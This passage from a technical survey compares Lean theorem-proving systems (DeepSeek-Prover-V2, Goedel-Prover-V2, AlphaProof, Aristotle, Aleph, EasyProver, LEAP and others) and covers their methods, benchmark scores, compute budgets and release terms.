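DeepSeek's main addition was a way to get proofs of theorems that its prover could not handle whole. Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is always even. A person might notice that n² + n equals n(n + 1), and that of two neighbouring whole numbers one must be even. A general model, DeepSeek-V3, writes such an argument in words and turns it into a Lean sketch:

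```lean
theorem sq_add_self_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have h1 : Even n ∨ Even (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h2 : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry
  have h3 : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  rw [h3]
  exact h2
```

Each line that begins with `have` states an intermediate claim, and `sorry` stands in for its proof. Lean warns about the gaps but still compiles the code, which confirms that the theorem follows from the claims. The last two lines replace n² + n with n(n + 1) and then use `h2`.

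A program now cuts out each claim as a theorem of its own and passes it to a small prover with 7 billion parameters, which is cheap to run many times. Each new theorem may assume the claims before it. For `h2` the small prover therefore has to show only that if n or n + 1 is even, then so is their product. Once it has solved all three, the program puts the pieces back:

```lean
theorem sq_add_self_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
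  have h1 : Even n ∨ Even (n + 1) := by
    rw [Nat.even_iff, Nat.even_iff]
    omega
  have h2 : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
    rcases h1 with h | h
    · exact h.mul_right (n + 1)
    · exact h.mul_left n
  have h3 : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by
    ring
  rw [h3]
  exact h2
```

For `h1`, the proof rewrites "even" as "leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2", and `omega` finishes the proof. For `h2`, `rcases` splits the proof into two cases. `ring` proves algebraic identities such as `h3`.

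Ren and colleagues applied this to problems that the small prover had failed to solve in one piece. They joined each assembled proof to DeepSeek-V3's natural-language reasoning and trained the large model on a few hundred such examples, so that it learned to plan and prove together. Early in reinforcement learning, they also penalised proofs that left out lemmas from the model's own plan. They used the subgoals as extra training problems, both with and without the earlier claims as assumptions. (Without `h1`, the prover would have to find the odd-and-even argument for `h2` by itself.) The finished model writes the subgoals and their proofs in a single pass, without the small prover.

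The paper does not compare this with a model trained without subgoals. The closest evidence is that DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems, almost as many as the finished 671-billion-parameter model. But they worked on those problems repeatedly during training, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on new ones.

LongCat-Flash-Prover gives better evidence, because it also splits up theorems at test time. Wang and colleagues ran it in three modes with a budget of 32 attempts, where each call to Lean counts against the budget. The percentages of problems solved were:

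| Mode | miniF2F | MathOlympiadBench | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 84.4 | 16.9 | 4.9 |
| Whole proof, with Lean's feedback | 90.2 | 27.5 | 10.4 |
| Sketch and lemmas, with Lean's feedback | 93.9 | 35.8 | 28.9 |

Sketching adds 3.7 points to the feedback mode on miniF2F, where little room for improvement remains, and 18.5 points on PutnamBench. When the system can also split up the lemmas it fails to prove, its PutnamBench score at 118 attempts rises from 31.7% to 41.5%. These budgets are only roughly equal, because an attempt at a lemma and an attempt at a whole theorem don't take the same amount of compute. Still, the larger gain on PutnamBench makes sense, since hard theorems benefit most from being split into easier lemmas.

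A user can also use a separate system to split theorems up for a prover. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes one that first tries to prove the theorem directly with Goedel-Prover-V2 and splits it up if that fails.

### Correcting errors or starting again

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where and why. Suppose the prover tries `omega` on `h3` above. The tactic handles only linear arithmetic and `h3` contains a product of unknowns, so Lean reports that `omega` could not prove the goal. Given this message, a prover can switch to `ring` and keep the rest of the proof. Lin and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2 to make such repairs, partly on examples they generated by running DeepSeek's largest prover on 144 high-end Nvidia processors. During reinforcement learning, the model had to write a new proof for half of the inputs and repair an existing one for the other half.

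With 32 attempts per problem, self-correction with up to two repairs per attempt raised the 32-billion-parameter model's miniF2F score from 88.1% to 90.4%, and the 8-billion model's from 84.6% to 86.7%. On PutnamBench, the larger model solved 57 problems instead of 43. But an attempt with two repairs can take three rounds of writing, so 32 of them may use as much compute as 96 attempts without repairs. Without repairs, the larger model scores 89.8% on miniF2F with 64 attempts and 90.5% with 128, so self-correction did about as well there as using the same compute for new attempts.

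More repairs made a clearer difference. With a longer context and up to five repairs per attempt, the model averaged 92.7% at 32 attempts, or at most 192 rounds of writing. Without repairs, it reached 92.2% after 8,192 attempts. Performance fell significantly when Lin and colleagues removed Lean's error messages and told the model only to try again, so the benefit comes largely from those messages.

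In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) suggest that repairs are learnable because a handful of error messages covers most failures. Three kinds made up about half of all errors for a Kimina prover on miniF2F, so a repair learned on one theorem can help with many others. Their system shows the model only the latest failed proof and its errors, which keeps the input short. At each step it either starts afresh or repairs an earlier failure, and a second model estimates which choice is most promising. More fresh attempts alone did not help the Kimina prover they started from, which solved 10 PutnamBench problems in 64 attempts and still only 10 in 256. Li and colleagues report that their method achieves the best published PutnamBench results for models of about 8 and 32 billion parameters at comparable budgets.

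Leang and colleagues take the opposite view. If a first attempt rests on a wrong idea, they argue, later repairs tend to inherit it, and starting again avoids the problem. Their 32-billion-parameter prover solved 88 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 fresh attempts, against 86 for Goedel-Prover-V2 with 184 self-correcting ones. They call the two budgets equal because they measure the work a model does in looking back over earlier text. For an attempt that reads m tokens and writes a, this is

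ma + a(a + 1)/2

which grows quickly with the long inputs that repairs require. By this measure the fresh attempts cost 5% less. But if one simply counts the tokens written, using the averages that Leang and colleagues give, the fresh attempts need about 19 million per problem and the self-correcting ones about 12 million. The two provers also had different training. The comparison shows that restarts can compete at large budgets, and it leaves open which method is better for a given model.

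### Practice problems of the right difficulty

A prover learns most from problems just beyond its current ability, and collections of competition problems contain too few of those. The Goedel team (Lin and colleagues) generates more in two ways. When a proof attempt gets stuck, the Lean tactic `extract_goal` turns what is left to prove into a new theorem. In the example above, if the prover had got as far as n(n + 1) and then failed, proving that n(n + 1) is even would become a practice problem. The team also uses a general model to write an easier version of each unsolved problem and a harder version of each solved one. Some of the new statements are false, so the team adds their negations, and the prover learns to recognise both true and false statements. The team does not report how many points the generated problems add by themselves.

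Leang and colleagues made the idea more specific by sorting the errors behind their failed proofs into seven kinds and having general models write simpler problems that isolate the step that went wrong. Lean accepted proofs for 79% of these problems, compared with 28% of the original set, as expected for problems designed to be easier. The new problems roughly doubled the number of verified proofs in the easy and medium parts of their training set.

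They then had another model rewrite each verified statement in five ways, for instance as a more general claim or as a lemma that might help to prove it. Their own prover wrote one proof for each variant. To save computing, they trained on every proof that addressed the right statement, without first checking the proofs in Lean. In a random sample of 2,000 that they later checked, 87.8% were valid. Training on some invalid proofs is a limited risk, since Lean still checks whatever the finished prover writes.

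To see whether the variants helped, they rewrote miniF2F's test problems in a similar way. Every prover they tried did worse on the rewritten set, but their 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.9 points and the 32-billion-parameter Goedel model lost 4.5. The test favours a prover trained on the same kind of rewriting, so it is weak evidence about other problems.

### Keeping the attempts different

Long training can make a prover's attempts too similar. Suppose a model always solves one of two problems and never the other. It solves half of them whether it gets one attempt at each or 32. A model with a 10% chance on each problem does much worse on a single attempt, but it has a 97% chance of solving each within 32 attempts, which makes it the more useful prover.

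Lin and colleagues saw their models drift towards the first kind late in training. Their remedy was to average the trained parameters θ with those of the starting model θ₀:

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

where α lies between 0 and 1. They do this after supervised training and again after reinforcement learning. A larger share of the starting model lowers success on a single attempt, but success within 32 attempts peaks at an intermediate mix. They show the effect in a graph and don't state it in points.

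### Training inside a repository

A proof about software usually depends on definitions and lemmas spread over many files, so a prover that sees only single theorems is poorly prepared for it. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), the announcement of a model released in July, describes reinforcement learning in two settings. In one, the model has to prove or disprove a given statement, submitting proofs to Lean and reading the errors until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In the other, it edits files in a folder, runs commands and uses Lean's editor tools to see what remains to be proved. It may have to summarise its work several times when the context fills up. A modified version of SafeVerify checks the final result against a list of target theorems.

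Mistral AI has published no comparison with and without either setting. It reports that the new Leanstral solved 43.2% of tasks within eight attempts on FLTEval, a test made from real changes to a Lean project on Fermat's Last Theorem. The previous version solved 31.9%, but the increase reflects everything that changed between the two versions.

The model's results depend heavily on how long each attempt may run. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 44 of PutnamBench's 672 problems when each attempt could use 50,000 tokens, 244 at 200,000, 493 at a million and 587 at four million. At the million-token limit, it used at most 8 million tokens per problem, fewer than the roughly 12 million Goedel-Prover-V2 needed to solve 86, so a larger token budget doesn't explain the newer model's lead. The improvement may come from long attempts with constant feedback or from a better starting model,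 but the published results can't separate the two.

### What the developers released

Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover are the most useful releases for a programme that wants to train a prover further on its own code, because their developers published training data along with the weights. The licence matters as much as the training data. Leanstral 1.5 is released under Apache-2.0, which allows commercial use and modification. A programme should read the licence in the repository of any other model before building on that model.

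In the table, "active" parameters are those a model uses for any one token. Their number largely determines how fast the model runs, but the computer still has to store all the model's parameters.

| Prover | Parameters | Base model | Licence | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (April 2025) | 7B and 671B | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base (7B), DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) | check repository | weights, ProverBench benchmark |
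| Kimina-Prover (2025) | 8B and 72B | Qwen2.5 (72B) | check repository | weights, translator, Lean server, corrected miniF2F |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (July–August 2025) | 8B and 32B | Qwen3 | check repository | weights, code, training data |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover (March 2026) | 560B, about 27B active | LongCat Mid-train Base | check repository | weights, code of the stricter proof check |
| Pythagoras-Prover (June 2026) | 4B and 32B | Qwen | check repository | weights, training data, rewritten miniF2F |
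| Leanstral 1.5 (July 2026) | 119B, 6B active | not disclosed | Apache-2.0 | weights, free online access, FLTEval |

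## How do the closed specialised systems find proofs?

Like the developers of open-weight provers, the developers of closed systems translate ordinary problems into Lean and reward their models for proofs that Lean accepts. The closed systems search for proofs differently, and some use far more computing power. Their owners disclose very different amounts about how they work. Google DeepMind has described AlphaProof in detail, including the formula that guides its search, while Axiom has described AxiomProver only in outline.

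### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, after trying it on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) described the method in *Nature* more than fifteen months later. AlphaProof is modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Every chess game starts from the same position, but each theorem gives a prover a new one, so the researchers first had to collect problems.

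Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems into Lean for AlphaProof, starting with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. The model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each problem. It translated correctly 60% of the time on a test with 50 olympiad problems, so many of the 80 million statements are probably wrong. AlphaProof can still learn from the wrong ones, because it tries to both prove and disprove statements and can learn from either result.

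The prover itself is a network with 3 billion parameters, fewer than any of the open-weight provers described so far. It reads Lean's current state, which consists of the assumptions and the remaining goals. It proposes several tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. Before the main training, it was trained on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib.

A search program uses the network's output to build a tree of partial proofs. Suppose the goal is again that n² + n is even. If the network proposes `omega`, Lean reports an error and the program discards the tactic. Another proposal might split the problem into two cases, n even and n odd. The proof needs both, so the program rates the pair by the harder case. If the network predicts that the even case needs two more tactics and the odd case five, the program rates the pair as five steps from the end and prioritises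 the odd case. If the odd case then proves hopeless, the program has spent little time on the easier one.

When several tactics are available at the same point, the program picks the one with the highest value of

γ^(T − 1) + c · p · √N / (m + 1)

Here T is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish the proof, counting this one, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The network's preference for the tactic is p. N is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this state, m is the number of times it has tried this one, and c sets how much the search explores. The first term is larger for tactics that seem close to a finished proof. If γ were 0.9, this term would be 1 for a tactic that should finish the proof at once and about 0.66 for one that should take five steps. The second term is larger for tactics that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried,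 so one pessimistic estimate doesn't permanently rule out a tactic.

In its main training, AlphaProof ran this search on the 80 million statements. A scheduling program prioritised statements that AlphaProof had hardly tried or solved only some of the time, and it raised the search budget after failures. The network then trained on the proofs and disproofs that the search found. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI processors (TPUs) running for 20 days. Producing the translations took another 100,000 TPU-days. After this training, searches needed much less computation. The finished system solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps each, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more steps.

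### Training on variants of one problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the problem at hand. Gemini writes variants of the statement, and a program adds more by systematically changing the assumptions and goals. For the theorem about n² + n, a variant might be that n(n + 1) is even, or that n² + kn is even for every odd k. Promising variants are used to generate new ones, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network then trains on the variants and the original together, and stops once it has proved the original. Until then, it can learn from proving some of the variants.

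Hubert and colleagues measured what each kind of effort adds on 258 past olympiad problems and 189 problems from PutnamBench. The percentages solved were:

| Average compute per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

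Going from two minutes to 12 hours takes 360 times the compute and adds about 11 points. Going from 12 hours to 500 days of training takes another thousand times as much and adds about 15 points on the olympiad problems and 17 on the Putnam problems. The table has no row for a plain search of 50 TPU-days, so some of the gain may come from the extra compute rather than the variants.

At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Their first attempts at one of the combinatorics problems failed for a day. Some problems required finding an answer before proving it, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. It then proved three problems, with two to three days of training on variants of each, and failed on both combinatorics problems.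 A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Other systems have since done better.

Google DeepMind has released the corrected benchmarks, sample proofs and pseudocode for AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues mention an interactive tool for exploring the system, but they don't describe any release of its weights or any paid service. A programme can learn from AlphaProof's design, but it can rely on the system for proofs only if DeepMind agrees to give it access.

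### Aristotle plans in words and searches in Lean

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a system that also searches one step at a time and works on the hardest remaining subgoal first. Its model is much larger, with more than 200 billion parameters, and reasons in words before choosing each step. It also writes comments between the tactics. The model has no access to its earlier hidden reasoning, so the comments help it follow its plan later in the proof. At every goal, the search may also try to prove the negation. If it succeeds, the goal is false and the search can abandon that branch.

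A second part of Aristotle supplies lemmas. A language model first writes a proof of the theorem in ordinary mathematical prose, then restructures it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs. It translates the lemmas' statements into Lean and corrects those that cause errors. The search tries the lemmas before the theorem and can use the ones it has proved. If the search still can't prove the theorem, the language model receives the list of lemmas, each marked as proved or unproved, and revises it, because the approach may have been wrong or its steps too large. Aristotle makes and revises this list while it works on the user's theorem, whereas DeepSeek used subgoals mainly to make training data.

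Aristotle's prose proofs can contain mistakes. In one proof for the 2025 olympiad, it confused a sequence that decreases at some point with one that decreases forever. It kept the main idea and filled the gap when it wrote the proof in Lean. Aristotle solved five of the six problems that year, working from statements that people had translated into Lean by hand.

*Euclean*, an outside project that translates geometry problems into Lean, gives an example of such a lemma (*Euclean*, 2026). In a triangle ABC with AB = AC, a point P divides BC into pieces BP = √3 and CP = 1, and the angle BAP is twice the angle CAP. The theorem is that AP = √2. Aristotle's lemma drops the triangle and keeps three equations about positive numbers x and y, which correspond to AP and the two equal sides:

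- 1 = x² + y² − √3·xy
- 3 = x² + y² − xy
- √3 = y² − x²

The first two give xy = √3 + 1, so x² + y² = 4 + √3, and the third then gives x² = 2. We still need to show that the triangle satisfies the equations.

In the same project's test on 100 translated problems, Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 undecided. It refuted some of the other 56, and the rest were trivial mistranslations or had concrete counterexamples. The refutations would also be useful in a verification programme.

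For olympiad geometry, Aristotle has a separate solver that works outside Lean. Its core, Yuclid, applies geometric rules and solves linear equations until it can derive nothing new. Harmonic has released Yuclid under an open licence, but few proof obligations in software verification need it.

Aristotle can also train while it works on a problem. It retrains on its own attempts at the theorem and the lemmas, so it doesn't need a large set of variants. The Harmonic Team found that this solved problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget. They also call it invaluable for definitions that have few supporting lemmas, because the model learns how to combine the basic facts. Most software projects are full of new definitions like these, so this may be the paper's most useful idea for a verification programme. But the main text gives no numbers for it.

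Harmonic says it published *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* to demonstrate that Aristotle's reasoning is reliable and to share what it had learned. The main text does not name the pretrained model that Harmonic started from or give the size of the training set or the total compute, so another laboratory could copy the design but not reproduce the system.

The product has changed since the 2025 paper, which describes the olympiad system. Harmonic's March 2026 Aristotle Agent accepts a problem in English and writes both the formal statement and the proof. It can also edit files inside a customer's Lean project or code repository, according to Harmonic's *The AI agent that proves software correct*. A programme shouldn't assume that the agent uses the same model or search as the olympiad system. Sharpe (2026), in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, a discussion among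 Lean users, found an earlier version faster than himself at filling gaps in simple tasks, but did not find its proofs "very nice-looking". Harmonic claims that leaders of large formalisation projects increasingly accept Aristotle's code without changes. Given these differing accounts, a programme should look at some of the proofs before deciding whether to use Aristotle.

### Seed-Prover and the limits of a published method

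ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached a similar level without searching for a proof one tactic at a time. According to the Harmonic Team, who compare it with their own system, it writes a whole proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. It also divides problems into lemmas and conjectures, and uses the lemmas it has proved in later attempts. *LeanGeo* (2025) lists four complete solutions by Seed-Prover at the 2025 olympiad, while the Harmonic Team report a gold-medal score, which required five. The higher count may include a proof produced after the contest.

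*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes the next version of the prover, which ByteDance trained as an agent. Unlike a whole-proof model, an agent can test a lemma partway through a proof and use the result to decide what to do next. The training also rewards good decisions of this kind. At test time, a further procedure uses a proof in ordinary language to guide the formal one. The paper reports that the new version solves 88% of PutnamBench with less compute than earlier leading systems.

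This account is detailed enough for other developers to borrow from. Mistral AI's Leanstral 1.5 had similar training, and anyone can download it. But a programme that only has a paper about a model can't run that model on its own code. To reproduce the model, it would have to collect the statements, set up Lean on many machines, pay for the training and hope for a similar result. Published proofs may be useful as training data, but they don't prove new obligations.

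A link to a project page can make a system look more available than it is. Before a programme plans to use Seed-Prover, it should find either a licensed download of the right version or an interface with terms of use.

### What Aleph and AxiomProver run on

Logical Intelligence's early publicity gave a misleading impression of Aleph. In December 2025, Jiang (2025) asked other Lean users about it in *Aleph Prover by Logical Intelligence*, and one replied that the company had mentioned only "non-autoregressive energy-based models". Such models score whole candidate solutions, while language models write one token after another. In a press release, the company likewise described itself as building "fully language-free" AI.

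Aleph uses language models; the energy-based model, Kona, is a separate project. In a series of runs completed by January 2026, Aleph solved 668 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. Logical Intelligence disclosed in its announcement that it had paired Aleph with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so in the terms used here Aleph was a harness around a general model. The company describes it as a layer that organises calls to other models and tools. Aleph prompts a model to divide the theorem into subproblems, requests Lean proofs of each, and changes the plan according to which ones succeed.

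By August 2026 Aleph had solved all 672 problems, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026). An average proof contained 18 lemmas or theorems and took about six hours and 2,500 calls to Lean. One took more than 37,000 calls. The company says that Aleph is not yet publicly available and that it has been fine-tuned for proofs about code. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but the company doesn't name the model. In a separate announcement, Logical Intelligence says it uses models like ChatGPT for "various research and training tasks", which leaves unclear which models run when a customer submits a theorem. A programme considering Aleph to avoid depending on a large AI laboratory would need to know which models it calls and whether it would still work without them.

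Axiom discloses AxiomProver's workflow but little about its models. Researchers enter a problem in ordinary language, the system translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Mathematicians then write an explanation for human readers, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In a post on the company's website, Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) describe AXLE, a hosted service that outsiders can use to check Lean proofs and extract theorems from files. Axiom also uses it to train "our in-house AI models", so the company trains its own models, but AxiomProver could still combine them with models from other companies.

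AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) records that Numina-Lean-Agent, an open-source system, also solved all 12, so that result, at least, doesn't require anything Axiom keeps secret.

### What an open-weight project could copy

Developers of open-weight provers already use many of the same ideas, including machine-translated problems, lemmas, reasoning in words and a preference for practice problems of medium difficulty. AlphaProof's network is small and would need little storage or computing power to run, but the scale of its training is harder to copy. Its developers used almost a hundred times as many formal statements as the 852,641 that Pythagoras-Prover's developers started from, and translation and training together took about 180,000 TPU-days. Hubert and colleagues consider training on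 this scale "likely beyond the reach of most academic research groups".

Training on variants requires the prover's weights but no secret technique, so a programme with a downloaded prover can generate variants of an obligation the prover has failed to prove and train on them. It's unclear whether this would work on a small budget, since the least compute Hubert and colleagues list for it is 50 TPU-days per problem. Retraining on the prover's own attempts, as Aristotle does, may take less compute because it doesn't require generating and testing so many variants first, but Harmonic has not published the figures needed to compare the two.

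Step-by-step search is less clearly an advantage. The Harmonic Team note that the lead on other benchmarks alternated between step-by-step and whole-proof systems in the two years before their paper. More recent systems such as Seed-Prover 1.5 and Leanstral 1.5 themselves determine when to call Lean, which makes the distinction less important.

The account of Aleph's 668 solved problems includes no trial of GPT-5.2 in a simpler harness, so it isn't possible to tell how much the company's own work contributes. The score may be mostly due to Aleph's planning, or GPT-5.2 might have solved most of the problems with a much simpler program around it.

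## Does a strong general model still need a specialised prover?

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition when it had to write each proof in one go, even with 128 attempts at each. Inside a harness called LEAP, the same model solved all twelve within two runs, with no extra training in Lean. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports both results. Aleph's makers published too little to separate the harness's contribution from the model's, but several research groups have now run tests that come closer to doing so.

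### How a general model works in a harness

The model starts with the formal statement and a set of tools. Suppose the statement is again that n² + n is even. The model might see that n² + n = n(n + 1) and guess that Mathlib has a lemma called `Nat.even_mul_consecutive`. It doesn't, so Lean reports an unknown name. The model then searches Mathlib for "the product of consecutive numbers is even", finds the right lemma, and tries again:

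```lean
theorem sq_add_self_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have h : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

A prover that writes whole proofs without tools would have to remember this lemma or prove it again.

For a longer proof, the model can state a lemma and pass it to another copy of itself. The second copy starts with an empty context, which helps because models get worse as their context fills up. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, found that in very long contexts Claude followed instructions much less well and struggled to stay on a single goal.

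### EasyProver

EasyProver, from October 2026, is one of the most successful published examples. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues built it at Amazon Web Services around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, again without further training (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026).

In EasyProver, a main agent receives the theorem. It can edit files, run commands, inspect Lean's goals, search for lemmas and start child agents. Each child gets a fresh context, a private copy of the project and the same tools, so it can start children of its own. A child may make dozens of tool calls on a lemma and then return only the finished proof, a counterexample or some partial findings. The parent's language model reads each result as it arrives, without waiting for the other children, and uses it to decide what to try next. AlphaProof makes that choice with a formula based on estimated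 proof lengths and visit counts.

A separate tool tries many tactics on the same goal at once and returns only one that works, so the agent doesn't have to read the rest of the output. In Ganguly and colleagues' example, the successful tactic is about 30 tokens long, while the output from all the trials is about 30,000.

The hardest proofs used more than 300 child agents, though no more than 64 can run at a time. One computer can't run Lean for that many, so EasyProver sends the checks to a pool of machines that already have Mathlib loaded. Loading Mathlib takes tens of seconds, but after that a machine can check a piece of code in about 0.2 seconds.

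EasyProver freezes the file up to the end of the theorem statement, so the agents can change only the proof, and it accepts a result only if Comparator does. Other agents can also change statements. While formalising a paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, Numina-Lean-Agent found that a lemma was false in a special case and repaired it by adding the assumption β = 0. A mathematician would welcome that, but an agent that did the same to a software specification would prove a weaker guarantee than the programme ordered. EasyProver can instead prove the negation of a false statement, which shows the programme that something is wrong.

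EasyProver proved 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems in one run. It also solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and resolved most tasks in several software benchmarks. Fable 5's training cutoff isn't public, so Ganguly and colleagues can't rule out that it saw solutions to some competition problems in training.

The parts of the harness were not tested separately, because each test would have required another full run over the benchmarks. Fable 5 was also not tested with Lean as a tool but without the harness. The scores therefore measure the model and harness together. Fable 5 might have solved nearly as many problems in a simple loop, or the child agents might be essential.

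### What the parts of a harness add

Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, started with a bare model and added one part at a time. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems. Without feedback, the model solved around 5% of them within 20 attempts, and more attempts hardly helped.

The largest gain came from showing the model its last attempt and Lean's error messages. But a model that sees only its last attempt tends to repeat older mistakes, so the next step was to give it a memory, either its last five attempts or a page of its own notes, which it revised after every failure. The model proved 7% more theorems on average with the notes than with the last five attempts, at a total cost 20% lower. Search tools also helped, but less than feedback or memory.

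With a larger thinking budget and up to 50 rounds per problem, the finished agent solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in a single run. But it could search the web as well as Mathlib, and Putnam solutions are easy to find online. Requena and colleagues allowed this because they think the main obstacle is writing valid Lean rather than finding the mathematical argument.

Kung and colleagues found some evidence for that view. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro correct proofs in ordinary language and asked it to translate them into Lean. It solved no more problems within 128 one-shot attempts than it had without the proofs.

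Inside a harness, ordinary-language proofs seem to help a great deal. Without an informal prover, Numina-Lean-Agent solved 4 of the 12 Putnam problems from 2025, using Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, with Opus 4.5 and a set of Lean tools. Liu and colleagues then added an informal prover, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof in words, checks it three times and revises it if any check fails, for up to 20 rounds. This raised the score to 11. The last problem, A5, needed a separate agent for its central lemma, with a hint from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The budget was about $50 for most problems, $300 for one and $1,000 for A5, and web search was off.

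The two results are compatible if a written proof helps only a model that can keep correcting its Lean version of that proof. The Numina result is also weaker evidence for Claude alone than it looks, because it relied on models from three companies.

LEAP adds a shared store of lemmas. LEAP first tries to prove a theorem directly, and if that fails, it writes a sketch that proves the theorem from some new lemmas. A theorem may have several sketches, and it is proved once all the lemmas in any one of them are proved. If two sketches rely on the same lemma, LEAP proves it once and uses it in both.

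Lean can confirm that a sketch is valid, but not that it makes the problem easier. In one failed run, LEAP reduced a theorem to a lemma identical to it, and kept repeating this step until its budget ran out. LEAP normally avoids this by asking the model whether the proposed lemmas are simpler. It solved A5 within two runs with this review, and failed eight times without it. A5 is a single problem, chosen because it was hard, so this result is weak evidence of how often the review matters.

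### Changing the model and changing the harness

Kung and colleagues also compared several harnesses on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that they released with the paper. The harnesses had two runs at each problem. The numbers of problems solved were:

| System | Models | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harness, 128 attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
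| Hilbert | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 11 | 2 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, with advice from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 13 |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 | 12 |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 |

The total was 20 with Gemini in the Numina harness. Replacing Gemini with Claude raised it to 36, while keeping Gemini and switching to the LEAP harness raised it to 42. So the choice of harness mattered at least as much as the choice between these two models. The comparison probably favours LEAP, since its developers ran the tests and had to adapt Numina's harness, which was designed around Claude Code, to work with Gemini alone.

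Requena and colleagues found a similar difference between the two model families. On their own, the Claude and Gemini models all solved about 5% of the problems within 20 attempts. In the minimal agent, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Much of this difference arose because Gemini kept importing files from old versions of Lean and Mathlib, even though the prompt gave the right versions. Bad imports caused 56% of the errors by Gemini 3 Flash and 33% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, but about 1% or less of those by the Claude models.

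A small weakness in a model can therefore waste many rounds in a harness, because the model repeats the same mistake in each one. The weakness may also be easy to fix. A team that gets poor results from a model should read some of the error messages before paying for a better one.

### Where specialised provers fall behind

The open-weight provers of 2025 trained mainly on competition problems, and their scores drop sharply on other mathematics. On LeanCat, a benchmark of category theory, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 9% of problems within 32 attempts. Opus 4.5 solved 12% within four attempts on its own and 59% in one run of the minimal agent. (Requena and colleagues took the first two figures from the benchmark's own paper, so the set-ups differ.)

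*Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, June 2026) tested 14 models under the same conditions on 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from miniCTX. The miniCTX problems are closer to what a software project needs, because each theorem depends on definitions and lemmas that come before it in the file. Each model had either 32 independent attempts or 32 rounds in which it was given its last proof and Lean's errors.

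With feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the miniF2F problems, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 86% of the miniCTX problems. The specialised models, two sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2 and the March version of Leanstral, did reasonably well on miniF2F, but on miniCTX, with independent attempts, they scored more than 20 percentage points below the worst general model.

The true gap is probably smaller. The Goedel models' scores didn't rise at all between 1 and 32 attempts, and Klingner and colleagues suspect that their setting for random variation never took effect. If so, the models wrote much the same proof 32 times. The Goedel models also had to use a generic prompt instead of the one they were trained on. miniCTX may favour newer general models, because many of the 50 problems, such as `IsAtom.bot_lt`, are lemmas in Mathlib that those models could have read in training.

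Studies disagree about whether specialised provers can learn from error messages. Kung and colleagues gave Goedel-Prover-V2-32B either 128 independent attempts or one attempt with up to 20 revisions. It solved three of 30 problems with independent attempts and two with revisions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from six to 11. In Klingner's test, feedback raised the same Goedel model's score by 16 points on miniF2F and 8 on miniCTX, but the baseline was weak because its 32 attempts were nearly identical. Goedel's developers, using their own prompt, also found that error messages helped. These results suggest that the prover can make the repairs it was trained to make, but doesn't adapt well to somebody else's harness.

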